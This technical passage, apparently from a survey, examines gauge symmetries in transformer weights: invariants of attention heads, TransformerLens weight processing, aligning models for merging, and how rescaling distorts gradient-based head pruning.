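The trace of C is the squared Frobenius norm of the QK matrix, the sum of its squared entries. For Qwen2.5-7B, with d = 3,584 and d_h = 128, computing the small matrix C takes about 59 million multiplications, while a full decomposition of the QK matrix takes on the order of d³, about 46 billion. (Yang and colleagues print 4.6 × 10^7 and 5.9 × 10^10, apparently with the leading digits swapped.) For a rotary head at offset D, R(D) W_K W_K^T R(D)^T replaces W_K W_K^T. The same method works for the OV matrix with (W_O^T W_O)(W_V W_V^T).

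The eigenvalues of the OV matrix carry different information from its singular values. If a head with d_h = 1 reads along r and writes along w, its OV matrix is w r^T. Its singular value is |w||r|, the strength of the map. The only eigenvalue that can be nonzero is r·w, which measures how much of what the head writes lies along the direction it reads. With r = (3, 1) and w = (2, −1), the singular value is 7.07 and the eigenvalue is 5. If w were (1, −3) instead, the singular value would be 10 but the eigenvalue would be zero. In general, the nonzero eigenvalues of W_O W_V are those of the smaller matrix W_V W_O, whose entries are the dot products of the head's read vectors with its write vectors.

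Rotations also preserve the eigenvalues of the QK matrix A, and Bento lists these eigenvalues among a head's invariants. Their invariance depends on normalization, however. The QK matrix compares two vectors instead of mapping one to another, so a general change S of stream coordinates turns it into S^(-T) A S^(-1), which has different eigenvalues. The OV matrix B becomes S B S^(-1), which has the same eigenvalues as B.

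### Token-to-token matrices

Multiplying a head's OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding gives W_U W_O W_V W_E, which has one row and one column per token. The entry in row t and column s is how much the head directly raises the logit of token t, before the final normalization, when it attends fully to token s. Similarly, W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E gives an attention score for each pair of query and key tokens. Both matrices leave out what other layers add to the embeddings, so they describe heads in early layers better than heads in late ones.

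In the smallest GPT-2, a vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrix such as W_U W_O W_V W_E has about 2.5 billion entries. One can store its factors instead and compute single rows when needed. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 by 64.

Even these matrices can change when the model's predictions do not. Adding the same vector to every row of W_U adds a constant to each column of the token matrix. In GPT-2, adding a vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding adds a constant to each row. Subtracting the mean of each column and then the mean of each row removes both effects. The entry for output token t and input token s is then measured relative to the average output token and the average input token.

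### Comparing two heads

Elhage and colleagues use composition scores to measure how much a later head uses what an earlier head wrote. The score is ‖AB‖ / (‖A‖‖B‖), using Frobenius norms, where B is the earlier head's OV matrix. A is the later head's QK matrix for composition through keys, the transpose of that matrix for queries, and the later head's OV matrix for values. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the key score through training in a small model, for the heads that eventually jointly copy repeated text.

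Once the weights have absorbed their gains, the score is invariant under every transformation in the table, and the overall scale of the stream cancels too. Without that step, the score is not invariant. In the example with read weights (1, 2) and write weights (2, −1), a one-dimensional version of the score is 0 before absorbing the gains and 5/(√10 · √5) = 0.71 after. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that such preprocessing substantially changes GPT-2 small's scores.

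They also object that inserting an invertible d by d matrix and its inverse between A and B preserves the product but changes the two norms. This overstates how arbitrary the score is, because the only such insertions a transformer allows between two layers are rotations, which preserve the norms, and diagonal rescalings, which absorbing the gains removes. Their other objection is stronger. A few directions with large singular values can dominate the score, so two heads can overlap in most of their directions and still score low.

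Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores singular values. It compares the subspace of the stream that the earlier head can write to with the subspace that the later head's queries read from. If U and U' have orthonormal columns that span these subspaces, the kernel is the squared Frobenius norm of U^T U', which ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to d_h for identical ones. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible change of head coordinates leaves such a subspace unchanged. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream score 64²/768, about 5.3, by the approximation of Yamagiwa and colleagues, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

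Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether high-scoring pairs contain the 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads that they had labelled by function, mostly following an earlier study of one task, identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.25 for a random ranking, averaged 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. The kernel also scored higher in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). For composition through values in GPT-2 small, the kernel scored 0.289 and Procrustes similarity, which compares two weight matrices after aligning them, scored 0.428. Procrustes alignment allows only rotations of the head's coordinates, so a general N could change the score without changing the model. Because the labels come largely from one task, a high score might also reflect a real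 connection that the task never uses.

Heads can also be similar without feeding into each other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the OV matrices of different heads by their Frobenius cosine similarity, which is the sum of products of matching entries divided by the product of the two Frobenius norms. Rotating the residual stream changes both matrices in the same way, so their similarity stays the same. The paper uses random matrices as a baseline. It also breaks W_V and W_O into components and plots the norm of each component's weights in every head, as suggestive evidence that heads share computations. Those norms are not invariant, because doubling one head's W_V and halving its W_O doubles that head's norm for every W_V component, though it can't turn a nonzero norm into zero.

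### What normalization adds

A head's input is the stream normalized to length √d, so its output has length at most σ_1 √d, where σ_1 is the largest singular value of its OV matrix. The effect of that output depends on the length of the stream it is added to, because the next normalization rescales the sum.

For example, suppose the stream is (1, 7) and a layer writes (4, −2), as in the earlier rotation example. A later neuron that reads the first coordinate after normalization gets an input of 0.2 before the write and 1 after it. If the stream is (10, 70) instead, the same write changes the neuron's input from 0.2 to only 0.285. The effect differs by a factor of about nine, even though the weights that produced the write are identical.

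The norm of the stream depends on the input and on all earlier layers, so a head's effect can't be calculated from its weights alone. Yao and colleagues note that this norm grows over the forward pass, so equal OV singular values in layer 2 and layer 30 don't indicate equal influence. The singular values are also fixed only up to the overall scale g of the stream, which multiplies all OV singular values by g and the entries of W_U W_O W_V W_E by g² but leaves ratios between heads unchanged.

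The QK matrix is different in this respect. Queries and keys are both computed from vectors of length √d, so no score can exceed σ_1 d/√d_h in size, and the scores go straight into the softmax. A very small QK matrix therefore forces nearly uniform attention, while a large one can produce sharp attention whatever the size of the stream.

### Predicting what a head does

Bento's prediction from weights alone concerns induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, so that after "A B ... A" they predict "B". The invariant ρ compares the positional part of a rotary head's QK matrix with the static product:

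ρ = average over D of ‖W_Q^T (R(D) − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_Q^T W_K‖²,

with Frobenius norms and offsets D = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the model's context length. In rotary plane j, the matrix R(D) − I amounts to a rotation combined with a stretch by 2|sin(Dθ_j/2)|, which is close to zero when the plane turns slowly. A head that does its matching mostly in slow planes therefore has a low ρ. If ρ is zero, the scores are the same at every sampled offset.

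Bento expected induction heads to have low ρ because they attend to matching content regardless of its position. To test this, Bento measured each head's induction score on repeated random sequences. The table gives the rank correlation between this score and ρ. It also gives the smallest fraction of heads, counting up from the lowest ρ, that includes the ten heads with the highest induction scores.

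| Model | Rank correlation | Ten strongest lie within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlation has the same sign in all four models, but it doesn't identify induction heads. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the 30% with the lowest ρ include about 300 candidates for ten induction heads. Bento interprets ρ as a capacity, so a head with high ρ may ignore position on a given input, and a head with low ρ may do something other than induction. The study includes no other weight-based predictor, so it doesn't show whether ρ does better than, for instance, the norm of the QK matrix. The formula for ρ leaves out the RMSNorm gains, so ρ is fully invariant only if one first absorbs them into the weights.

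Bento also used ρ to choose which heads should receive YaRN, a method that adjusts rotary frequencies so that a model can process longer texts. In Mistral-7B, applying YaRN to every head raised perplexity from 7.63 to 19.37 on short texts and from 5.44 to 162.96 on long ones. Applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity less, to 12.92 and 130.34. But changing half as many heads would probably do less damage however they were chosen, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half. Both tests also stayed within the context length the model was trained for, where it needs no extension.

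Yang and colleagues used a different invariant and included such controls. They computed the effective rank of the QK matrix by dividing its singular values by their sum, taking the entropy of the normalized values, and exponentiating it. The width-two head has singular values 10.86 and 3.16 and an effective rank of 1.70, out of a maximum of 2. The study found that heads with low effective rank tend to attend far back in the text, while those with high effective rank attend mostly to recent tokens. The researchers then let half of each layer's heads attend to the whole text and restricted the rest to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. The table gives average scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

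| Heads that see the whole text | Average score |
|---|---|
| All heads | 48.65 |
| Lowest effective rank | 47.55 |
| Chosen by Frobenius norm | 40.05 |
| Chosen by largest singular value | 39.59 |
| Chosen by stable rank | 32.46 |
| Random half | 30.89 |
| Highest effective rank | 23.31 |

The gap in results between the lowest and highest effective rank is strong evidence that the QK spectrum reflects what a head does. Invariance makes a measure well defined for a model but does not guarantee that it will be useful. All four weight-based criteria are functions of the same singular values, which head transformations and rotations preserve, yet their results range from near random to almost full performance. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value, also measures how concentrated the singular values are, but it did little better than chance.

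Yang and colleagues computed effective rank from the static product W_Q^T W_K, which doesn't determine a rotary head, so they repeated the calculation with rotations for offsets up to 128,000 tokens. The ranking of heads within each layer hardly changed, with an average rank correlation above 0.98 in three models, and the LongBench score was 47.58 instead of 47.55.

### Curvature and the bispectrum

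Under Tran and colleagues' conditions, we can tell whether two plain attention layers compute the same function by comparing their QK and OV matrices head by head. *Curvature Meets Bispectrum* (Wang and Wang, 2026) connects two more abstract invariants that serve the same purpose. The first is the curvature of the quotient, where distance is measured with the Fisher-Rao metric. This metric comes from the Fisher information, so it assigns zero length to any movement along an orbit. The second is the bispectrum, which comes from signal processing. For an ordinary signal, it multiplies three Fourier coefficients in a combination that stays the same when the signal shifts in time. Unlike the power spectrum, it retains phase information.

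In a linearized regime, the curvature gives a provable lower bound on the energy of the bispectrum. High curvature therefore guarantees high bispectral energy, but low curvature doesn't guarantee low energy. In experiments with 4 to 24 heads, the bound held in 98.9% of cases, and the relation persisted through 10,000 training steps. A test for equivalent models that combines both invariants runs substantially faster than the algebraic method alone.

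Wang and Wang also describe a second kind of curvature, which concerns the weights and not just the functions. Suppose the weights change in small steps, none with a component along the orbit, until the model computes its original function again. The weights generally end at a different point on the same orbit, and which point depends on the path taken. Every invariant has the same value at the starting and ending points.

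## Choosing one standard set of weights among the equivalent ones

Invariants describe a network without reference to arbitrary coordinates, but software runs models from weights. Invariants can also be larger than the weights they are computed from. In GPT-2 small, one head's QK matrix has 589,824 entries, six times as many as W_Q and W_K together. Averaging two models, comparing them entry by entry or looking at single coordinates requires actual weights, so a gauge-fixing rule is more practical for these tasks.

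If a rule picks exactly one setting from each orbit, every entry of the chosen weights is an invariant. For example, if the rule sets a = 1 in the network abx, the remaining weight b equals the product ab. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* argues against choosing frames, because a preferred direction may obscure the relations between vectors. But one of its constructions computes a frame from the hidden states and rewrites the states in that frame, which is gauge fixing with a rule that depends on the data. In the physics method the paper borrows from, a frame that removes only part of a symmetry leaves residual transformations, as do most recipes for choosing standard transformer weights.

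### What TransformerLens does to the weights

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens. Its documentation, in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, describes five processing steps, of which the main function runs the first four by default. The library stores tokens as rows, so its own formulas are the transposes of these:

1. Fold the normalization. Absorb the LayerNorm's gains and shift into each read matrix and its bias, as in the procedure for rotating the stream, and then subtract from each row its mean. This removes the freedom to trade gains and shifts against read weights, and the freedom to add a constant to a row of a read matrix.
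2. Centre the write matrices. Subtract the mean from each column of W_E, W_O and W_out, and from each position vector and output bias. This removes the freedom to write along the all-ones direction.
3. Centre the unembedding. Subtract the average row of W_U from every row. This removes the freedom to add the same number to all logits. The logits themselves change, but the probabilities do not.
4. Fold the value biases. Add W_O b_V from every head to the layer's output bias and set b_V to zero. This removes the exchange between the two kinds of bias.
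5. Refactor the heads, an experimental option. Use a singular value decomposition to choose W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. This removes most of the freedom in M and N.

The order within step 1 matters because centring the read weights before folding in the gains can change a neuron's input. Suppose a neuron has read weights (1, 2) behind a LayerNorm with gains (3, 0.5) and no shift, and the normalized stream is (1, −1). The neuron's input is 3 − 1 = 2. Folding in the gains gives weights (3, 1), and centring them gives (1, −1), which leaves the input at 2. Centring first gives (−0.5, 0.5), and folding in the gains then gives (−1.5, 0.25), which changes the input to −1.75.

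Some of these steps don't work for every model. According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, the library folds only the gains for RMSNorm models and does not centre their read and write weights, because RMSNorm's output depends on the mean. It does not fold normalization in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to some of several MLPs. It also advises against processing weights in reduced precision, where rounding errors are larger.

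The four default steps fix about 158,000 of GPT-2 small's 1,347,353 known free directions. The 1.18 million directions inside the heads remain, so the entries of W_V are as arbitrary after processing as before. Step 1 also creates a new freedom, because the processed GPT-2 is an untied model, whose residual stream can rotate.

### Balanced factors

For the OV matrix, step 5 computes the decomposition W_O W_V = U S V^T, keeping d_h singular values, and sets W_O = U and W_V = S V^T. The columns of U are orthonormal, so the head's weighted sum of values has the same length as the vector it writes to the stream. For the QK matrix, also decomposed as U S V^T, it sets W_Q = S^(1/2) U^T and W_K = S^(1/2) V^T, which splits each singular value evenly because queries and keys play similar roles. The result is balanced, meaning W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T, and here both equal S.

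The table applies this to a head with d = d_h = 2, listing each matrix by its rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (1.6, 3.8), (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.2, 1.6), (−0.8, 0.6) |
| W_K | (1, 0), (−1, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1) |
| QK matrix | (2.4, −0.8), (3.2, 0.6) | (2.4, −0.8), (3.2, 0.6) |
| W_Q W_Q^T | (17, 1), (1, 1) | (4, 0), (0, 1) |
| W_K W_K^T | (1, −1), (−1, 2) | (4, 0), (0, 1) |

The columns of the QK matrix are perpendicular, with lengths 4 and 1, so these lengths are the singular values, U has columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and V is the identity. Multiplying the columns of U by 2 and 1, the square roots of the singular values, gives the rows of the new W_Q. Scaling the columns of V in the same way gives the rows of the new W_K. The matrix M that connects the original and new weights has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1).

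Balancing the factors reduces the sum of the squared entries of W_Q and W_K from 21 to 10. This is twice the sum of the singular values of the QK matrix, and no factorization of this matrix can have a smaller total. Weight decay penalizes this sum, so it favours balanced factors during training.

Balance determines the weights only up to a rotation or reflection. Suppose both products equal an invertible matrix B, and a transformation M keeps them equal to each other. Then M B M^T = M^(-T) B M^(-1), which rearranges to XBX = B with X = M^T M. It follows that B^(1/2) X B^(1/2) is a positive definite matrix whose square is B². The only such matrix is B, so X is the identity and M is a rotation or reflection. For d_h = 64, balance fixes 2,080 of the 4,096 gauge dimensions. Requiring the common matrix to be diagonal fixes the remaining 2,016 if the singular values are all different.

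### When the decomposition gives no stable answer

When singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not uniquely determined. Nearly equal singular values are more common and cause almost as much trouble. For example, the singular vectors of the matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 1) are the coordinate axes, but changing the two zeros to 0.001 turns them by about 32 degrees. Two nearly identical heads can therefore have very different standard weights. When several singular values are nearly equal, the subspace that their singular vectors span is stable, even though the individual vectors are not.

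Sorting the rows by singular value fixes their order when the singular values are well separated, but it leaves their signs free. Negating the same row of W_Q and W_K preserves the scores, so a head of width 64 has 2^64 equivalent choices of sign. One could fix the signs by making the entry with the largest absolute value in each row of W_Q positive. This rule depends on the residual stream's coordinates, and a small change in the weights can flip a whole row if its two largest entries have opposite signs and nearly equal size.

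TransformerLens handles biases by appending b_Q and b_K to W_Q and W_K as weights on an extra input that always equals one, then decomposing the product of the enlarged matrices. But the key bias has no effect on the output of a head without rotary positions, such as those in GPT-2. Two copies of GPT-2 that differ only in a key bias therefore compute the same function but generally get different query and key weights from this procedure. Setting the key biases to zero first avoids this.

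With rotary positions, the procedure changes the function the model computes, because the M it chooses generally mixes rotary planes or stretches a plane unevenly. If the two coordinates in the example form one plane and R rotates it by 90 degrees, W_Q^T R W_K has rows (0.8, −1.6) and (4.4, −3.8) before balancing and (−1.6, −1.2) and (1.2, −1.6) after. TransformerLens therefore stops with an error when someone requests refactoring for a rotary model. The check runs before the whole routine, so it also blocks the OV refactoring, which would be valid.

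A rotary head still allows a weaker form of balancing. Each plane has one free scale and one free angle. One can choose the scale so that the plane's two rows of W_Q, taken together, have the same norm as its two rows of W_K. In the example, multiplying the query rows by 0.64 and dividing the key rows by 0.64 balances them and reduces the sum of squares from 21 to 14.7, compared with 10 for unrestricted balancing. Rotating the plane until its two query rows are perpendicular, with the longer one first, fixes the angle up to a half turn.

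Heads that share keys need a joint decomposition. If the model doesn't use rotary positions, one can place the W_Q matrices of a group side by side and balance the resulting wide matrix against the shared W_K.

### Neurons and the stream

For a ReLU neuron, the simplest rule sets |w| = 1 and moves the scale into the output weights. The rule is undefined when w = 0, and for very small w it can produce a very large bias, because b becomes b/|w|. It also has to come after folding the gains into the weights, because folding changes the length of w. GELU neurons have no scale to fix. For SwiGLU, one can set the value vector u to unit length, but its sign remains free. Sorting can put the neurons in a standard order, though a tiny change can swap neurons with nearly equal sorting keys.

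To fix the rotation of the residual stream, one can take the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix K as coordinate axes, provided that K becomes GKG^T when the stream is rotated by G. W_E W_E^T is one such matrix, and its eigenvectors are the principal axes of the token embeddings (without subtracting their mean). The covariance of the activations is another, which Ashkboos and colleagues used for compression, but it depends on the choice of text. Whichever matrix one chooses, the sign of each axis remains arbitrary, and some axes are unstable because some of the hundreds of eigenvalues are nearly equal.

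CRG, a forum commenter, describes trying the embedding version on GPT-J and on the image model CLIP ViT-B. The rotation seemed to make the weights near the first layer sparser, with the effect shrinking in deeper layers and much weaker in GPT-J than in CLIP. Some axes were easy to interpret, such as one related to token frequency. The comment gives no measurements, but the effect would plausibly fade with depth, because the embeddings contain little information about which directions later layers use.

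### Aligning one model to another

Two models can be compared without an absolute standard by fixing the weights of one and choosing the member of the other's orbit that is closest to them.

Averaging the weights of two equivalent models can change the function they compute unless the models are aligned first. In the network abx, the weights (a, b) = (2, 3) and (6, 1) both compute 6x, but their average, (4, 2), computes 8x. The average of (2, 3) and (−2, −3) computes zero. In either case, moving the second model along its orbit to (2, 3) before averaging gives an average that still computes 6x. Researchers measure the harm from averaging with the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two models exceeds the value interpolated from the losses at its ends.

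Theus and colleagues compare several ways to align models. Their weight matching uses no data and cycles through the following steps:

1. Collect the weights that touch the stream into matrices R_A and R_B with d rows, and find the rotation or reflection G that minimizes ‖R_A − G R_B‖. If R_A R_B^T has the singular value decomposition U S V^T, the answer is G = U V^T.
2. Match heads by the differences between their QK and OV matrices.
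3. Match MLP neurons by the similarity of their input and output weights.

Equal singular values cause no problem in step 1, because rotating the tied columns of U and V together leaves U V^T unchanged. G is unstable only when R_A R_B^T has a singular value close to zero. A tiny change in the weights can then reverse the sign of that direction and make G jump.

Learned matching starts from this solution and adjusts the rotation and the matchings by gradient descent. At each step it averages the two models, giving the first a random weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and minimizes the loss of the averaged model. It does not learn M or N. The experiments used vision transformers with six layers and width 256 as image classifiers, and GPT-2-style language models with six layers and width 512. The table shows the loss barriers.

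| Alignment | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Much of the improvement over permutations comes from rotating the residual stream. The remaining loss increase of 0.41 on text still multiplies perplexity by about 1.5, and that result comes from a single pair of small models.

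Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, which match one neuron to a weighted mixture of others. These often improved the averaged model, but they are not gauge transformations, so the aligned model no longer computes exactly what it did before.

Li and Shen, in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, align pairs of public checkpoints. In each Pythia pair, one model trained on the original Pile and the other on a deduplicated version. In the ViT-B pair, one model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, and the other trained only on ImageNet-1k. Their dual learned matching keeps the order of heads and neurons from weight matching. For both models at once, it learns a rotation and scale of the residual stream, as well as an M and an N for each head. They measure barriers against the mean of the two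 endpoint losses. The table labels the method of Theus and colleagues "learned" and marks unreported results with a dash.

| Pair | None | Weight matching | Learned | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| HuggingFaceFW 1.8B | 7.50 | – | – | 0.55 |
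| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching worked well on the small models but does almost nothing here. The head transformations matter most in the image models. Without M and N, the barrier for ViT-B rises from 0.82 to 1.48. For Pythia-160M, leaving out N raises the barrier from 0.18 to 0.37, but leaving out M changes nothing, likely because Pythia uses rotary positions, which restrict M.

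### What a barrier says about two models

A barrier that remains after alignment could mean that the models learned incompatible solutions, or that the search missed a better alignment or left out part of the symmetry group. So the measured barrier is only an upper bound on the lowest barrier that alignment can reach.

Li and Shen provide evidence that searches do fall short. Transforming both models adds no freedom. If G_A and G_B are the rotations of the two models, an averaged write matrix is

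λ G_A W_A + (1 − λ) G_B W_B = G_A [λ W_A + (1 − λ) G_A^T G_B W_B].

The leading factor G_A is a gauge transformation of the averaged model, so rotating only model B, by G_A^T G_B, gives the same function at every λ. The same argument covers M and N. A one-sided alignment can therefore match any barrier that a two-sided one reaches. Yet for Pythia-160M, the one-sided version of their method stopped at a barrier of 0.27, while the two-sided version reached 0.18, so gradient descent did not reach the best one-sided alignment. The starting point also affects the result. When Theus and colleagues started learned matching from the identity, a barrier remained after 15 epochs, whereas the usual start from weight matching removed it within two.

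This makes the 1.53 for OLMo-7B hard to interpret. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization play a role besides model size, but their experiments don't separate these causes from a failed search. A control could apply a random gauge transformation to a copy of OLMo-7B and align the copy with the original. The best possible barrier is then zero, so any remaining barrier would come from the search.

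A barrier near zero shows only that some choice of coordinates puts both models on a line of low-loss models. The two models may still compute different functions. For example, the two Pythia-6.9B checkpoints have perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0 on WikiText, so they compute different functions and no gauge transformation turns one into the other.

Learned alignments also adapt to the data they train on. Li and Shen fit and evaluate their language-model alignments on separate parts of WikiText. The Pythia-160M endpoints have perplexities of 71.3 and 64.7, but the model one tenth of the way along the aligned line has 45.4. The transformations leave the endpoints' functions unchanged, so the gain comes from mixing the two sets of weights in coordinates that suit WikiText. The worst model on the line has a perplexity of 82.5. Its loss is about 0.6 higher than that of the model at one tenth, a difference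 more than three times the reported barrier.

Merged models do worse on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the unaligned average 35.5% and the dual-matched average 64.4%. On PIQA, a physical reasoning test with two answer options, the same three models scored 71.0%, 54.4% and 56.4%, so alignment recovered very little. Li and Shen attribute the gap partly to the small amount of data they used to learn the alignment, and they leave larger runs to future work.

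## Testing whether a measurement depends on the choice of coordinates

When a measurement is a short matrix formula, one can work out by hand whether it is invariant. This is much harder for a score that a program computes in many steps, such as a gradient-based ranking followed by a cutoff. One can instead run the program on two copies of the model that differ only by a gauge transformation and compare the results.

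### The procedure

Kim designed a version of this test for gradients, but it works for any measurement:

1. Copy the model and apply a transformation that its architecture allows.
2. Run both copies on the same inputs. Record the largest difference between their logits and the share of inputs on which the top prediction changes. If either is larger than rounding can explain, stop and look for the mistake.
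3. Compute the measurement on both copies. If it should change in a known way, as a direction does when the stream rotates, undo that change first.
4. Compare the decisions based on it, such as which heads to delete, and the accuracy that results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a quantity that is known to be invariant. If it differs too, the test code has a bug.

The test should compare scores and decisions separately, because every score can double without changing the ranking, and the ranking can change without much effect on accuracy. A changed decision proves that the measurement depends on the coordinates, but an unchanged one shows only that this transformation didn't affect the decision on this model.

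### Which transformations to try

The table shows which properties of a head's keys each transformation changes.

| Transformation | Key norms | Cosines between keys | Largest coordinate of a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale per head | Change | Same | Same |
| Rotation (no rotary positions) | Same | Same | Can change |
| General M (no rotary positions) | Change | Change | Can change |
| Rotary model, one angle per plane | Same | Same | Can change |
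| Rotary model, one scale per plane | Change | Change | Can change |

Kim recommends scaling each head by a different factor, using three ranges: 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10. A common factor would multiply, for example, every W_Q gradient by the same number and leave their ranking unchanged. Scaling whole heads is not enough to test a measurement based on angles, because it doesn't change them. With rotary positions, each plane can still have its own scale and angle, but Kim's checklist states that only the scalar part of the query-key freedom survives. A test built on that checklist would pass any score that uses cosines between keys.

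A general M should be well-conditioned, meaning that the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value is small, because a badly conditioned M amplifies rounding errors. This ratio is at most 4 if M is built as U S V^T, where U and V are random rotations and S is diagonal with entries between 0.5 and 2. For a 64 by 64 matrix of independent normal random numbers, the ratio is typically in the hundreds.

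### When the logits disagree

In a GPT-style model, the first token attends only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 regardless of its score. An error on the query-key side therefore leaves the logits at the first position unchanged, which helps locate the mistake.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The difference nearly vanishes in 64-bit arithmetic | Rounding |
| Only later positions differ | An error in queries or keys, such as a query bias left untransformed |
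| The first position differs too | An error in values, MLPs or the stream, such as a value bias left untransformed |
| One scale per head works, but a general M fails | Rotary positions or query-key normalization |
| One scale per group works, but one per head fails | Heads that share keys and values |

Doubling W_Q while leaving W_K unchanged distinguishes rotary positions from query-key normalization, because the logits stay nearly the same only if the head normalizes its queries. With tied embeddings, if the software stores W_E and W_U as one matrix, folding the final gains into W_U also changes every token's embedding.

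A forgotten bias doesn't always show up. In GPT-2, for example, the softmax cancels the key bias, so leaving it untransformed changes no logits.

In Kim's tests on text classifiers, correct transformations changed no logit by more than 2.28 × 10^(-5), but for GPT-2-medium the largest change was 6.45 × 10^(-3). The published code rejects a run if any logit changes by more than 0.01 or if more than 0.1% of predictions change. Kim also turned off a faster but less precise mode of matrix multiplication on the GPUs.

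The check itself needs testing with a transformation that should fail it, such as applying the same non-orthogonal M to queries and keys. Wang and Wang used invalid transformations of GPT-2 for this. Logits that match to the last bit may mean that the transformation was never applied to the weights, although rescaling by powers of two can also produce an exact match.

### Why raw gradient size can give any ranking

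Many pruning methods treat a large gradient as a sign of importance. Kim proves that rescaling can put the heads in any order by raw gradient size without changing the function the model computes.

Let u and v be the norms of the loss gradients for a head's W_Q and W_K, both nonzero, and let the head's score be √(u² + v²). Multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c changes the gradient norms to u/c and cv, so the squared score becomes

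S(c)² = u²/c² + c²v².

The squared score is smallest at c² = u/v, where it equals 2uv, and it grows without limit as c goes to zero or infinity. By continuity, the score can take any value from √(2uv) upward. We can therefore produce any chosen ranking of the heads by choosing target scores in that order, all above the largest of the heads' minimum scores, and solving a quadratic equation in c² for each head. We can solve for each head separately because rescaling one doesn't change the gradients of the others.

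Suppose head A has gradient norms 4 and 3, giving a score of 5, and head B has norms 1 and 1, giving 1.41. Dividing B's W_Q by 6 and multiplying its W_K by 6 changes B's norms to 6 and 1/6 and its score to 6.00. B then ranks above A, although both heads compute the same function as before. Each head's minimum score over all such rescalings, 4.90 for A and 1.41 for B, is the same in every rescaled copy.

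Kim applied this construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small text model, and reversed the ranking of that layer's 12 heads. The scales ranged from 0.159 to 4.53, and no logit changed by more than 7.63 × 10^(-6).

### What happened in trained models

The theorem shows that some choice of scales gives a misleading ranking. Kim also tested scales not chosen to produce a particular ranking. The main set of 66 tests used text classifiers for four tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. In each test, Kim rescaled either the query-key pair or the value-output pair in one layer, with factors from 0.125 to 10 across its 12 heads, then ranked the heads by gradient norm on 128 validation examples. No predicted label changed, but the median overlap between the top three heads in the original and rescaled models was 1/3, compared with an average of 1/4 for two random choices of three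 heads out of 12.

Gradient size also matters in private training, which limits how much the model reveals about each example by shortening that example's gradient if it exceeds a threshold. With the threshold fixed at the median gradient size before rescaling, rescaling changed whether the gradient was shortened for 20.8% of examples in the median test and 50% in the worst.

Smaller scales disrupted the rankings less, but did not always reduce accuracy less. The table gives the average top-3 overlap in 324 further tests on DistilBERT. The other columns give results for RoBERTa, another text model, on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, after deleting the 22 of its 144 heads with the smallest gradients. Agreement is the number of heads deleted from both copies divided by the number deleted from at least one.

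| Range of scales | Top-3 overlap, DistilBERT | Agreement on deleted heads, RoBERTa | Accuracy gap, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.787 | 0.630 | 17.89 points |
| 0.25 to 4 | 0.605 | 0.517 | 18.38 points |
| 0.125 to 10 | 0.512 | 0.375 | 19.85 points |

On SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy gap stayed below one point at every range, although the deleted heads still differed.

In 14 tests that ranked all of a classifier's heads together, the ELECTRA case had the largest gap between pruned models. The ranking from the published weights removed all 12 heads in the last layer, and the pruned model scored 50.92%. The ranking from the rescaled copy kept two of those heads, and the pruned model scored 94.84%, close to the unpruned model's 95.18%. The rescaling was arbitrary and happened to give the better result. Gradient size was a poor guide to which heads to prune here, even in the original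 coordinates.

### How often this matters in practice

Balancing the eight public models that Kim measured required scales between 0.918 and 1.055 for queries and keys, and between 0.837 and 1.077 for values and outputs. A scale of 0.837 changes a head's gradient score by at most about 20%. Balancing these models therefore can't reverse the ranking of two heads whose scores differ by more than a factor of about 1.43, but it can reverse the ranking of heads with closer scores. The narrowest range in the table, 0.5 to 2, is much wider than the range of scales these models required.

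Kim ran a comparison at natural scale, deleting 28 of RoBERTa's heads in four rounds and recomputing the gradients each time. The final accuracy was 89.22% when starting from the published weights and 88.24% when starting from a balanced copy. This is a single model and task, but it suggests that ordinary imbalance has a modest effect on pruning. The larger gaps are more relevant when a compression tool has rescaled or rotated the weights before someone computes gradients.

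### Remedies

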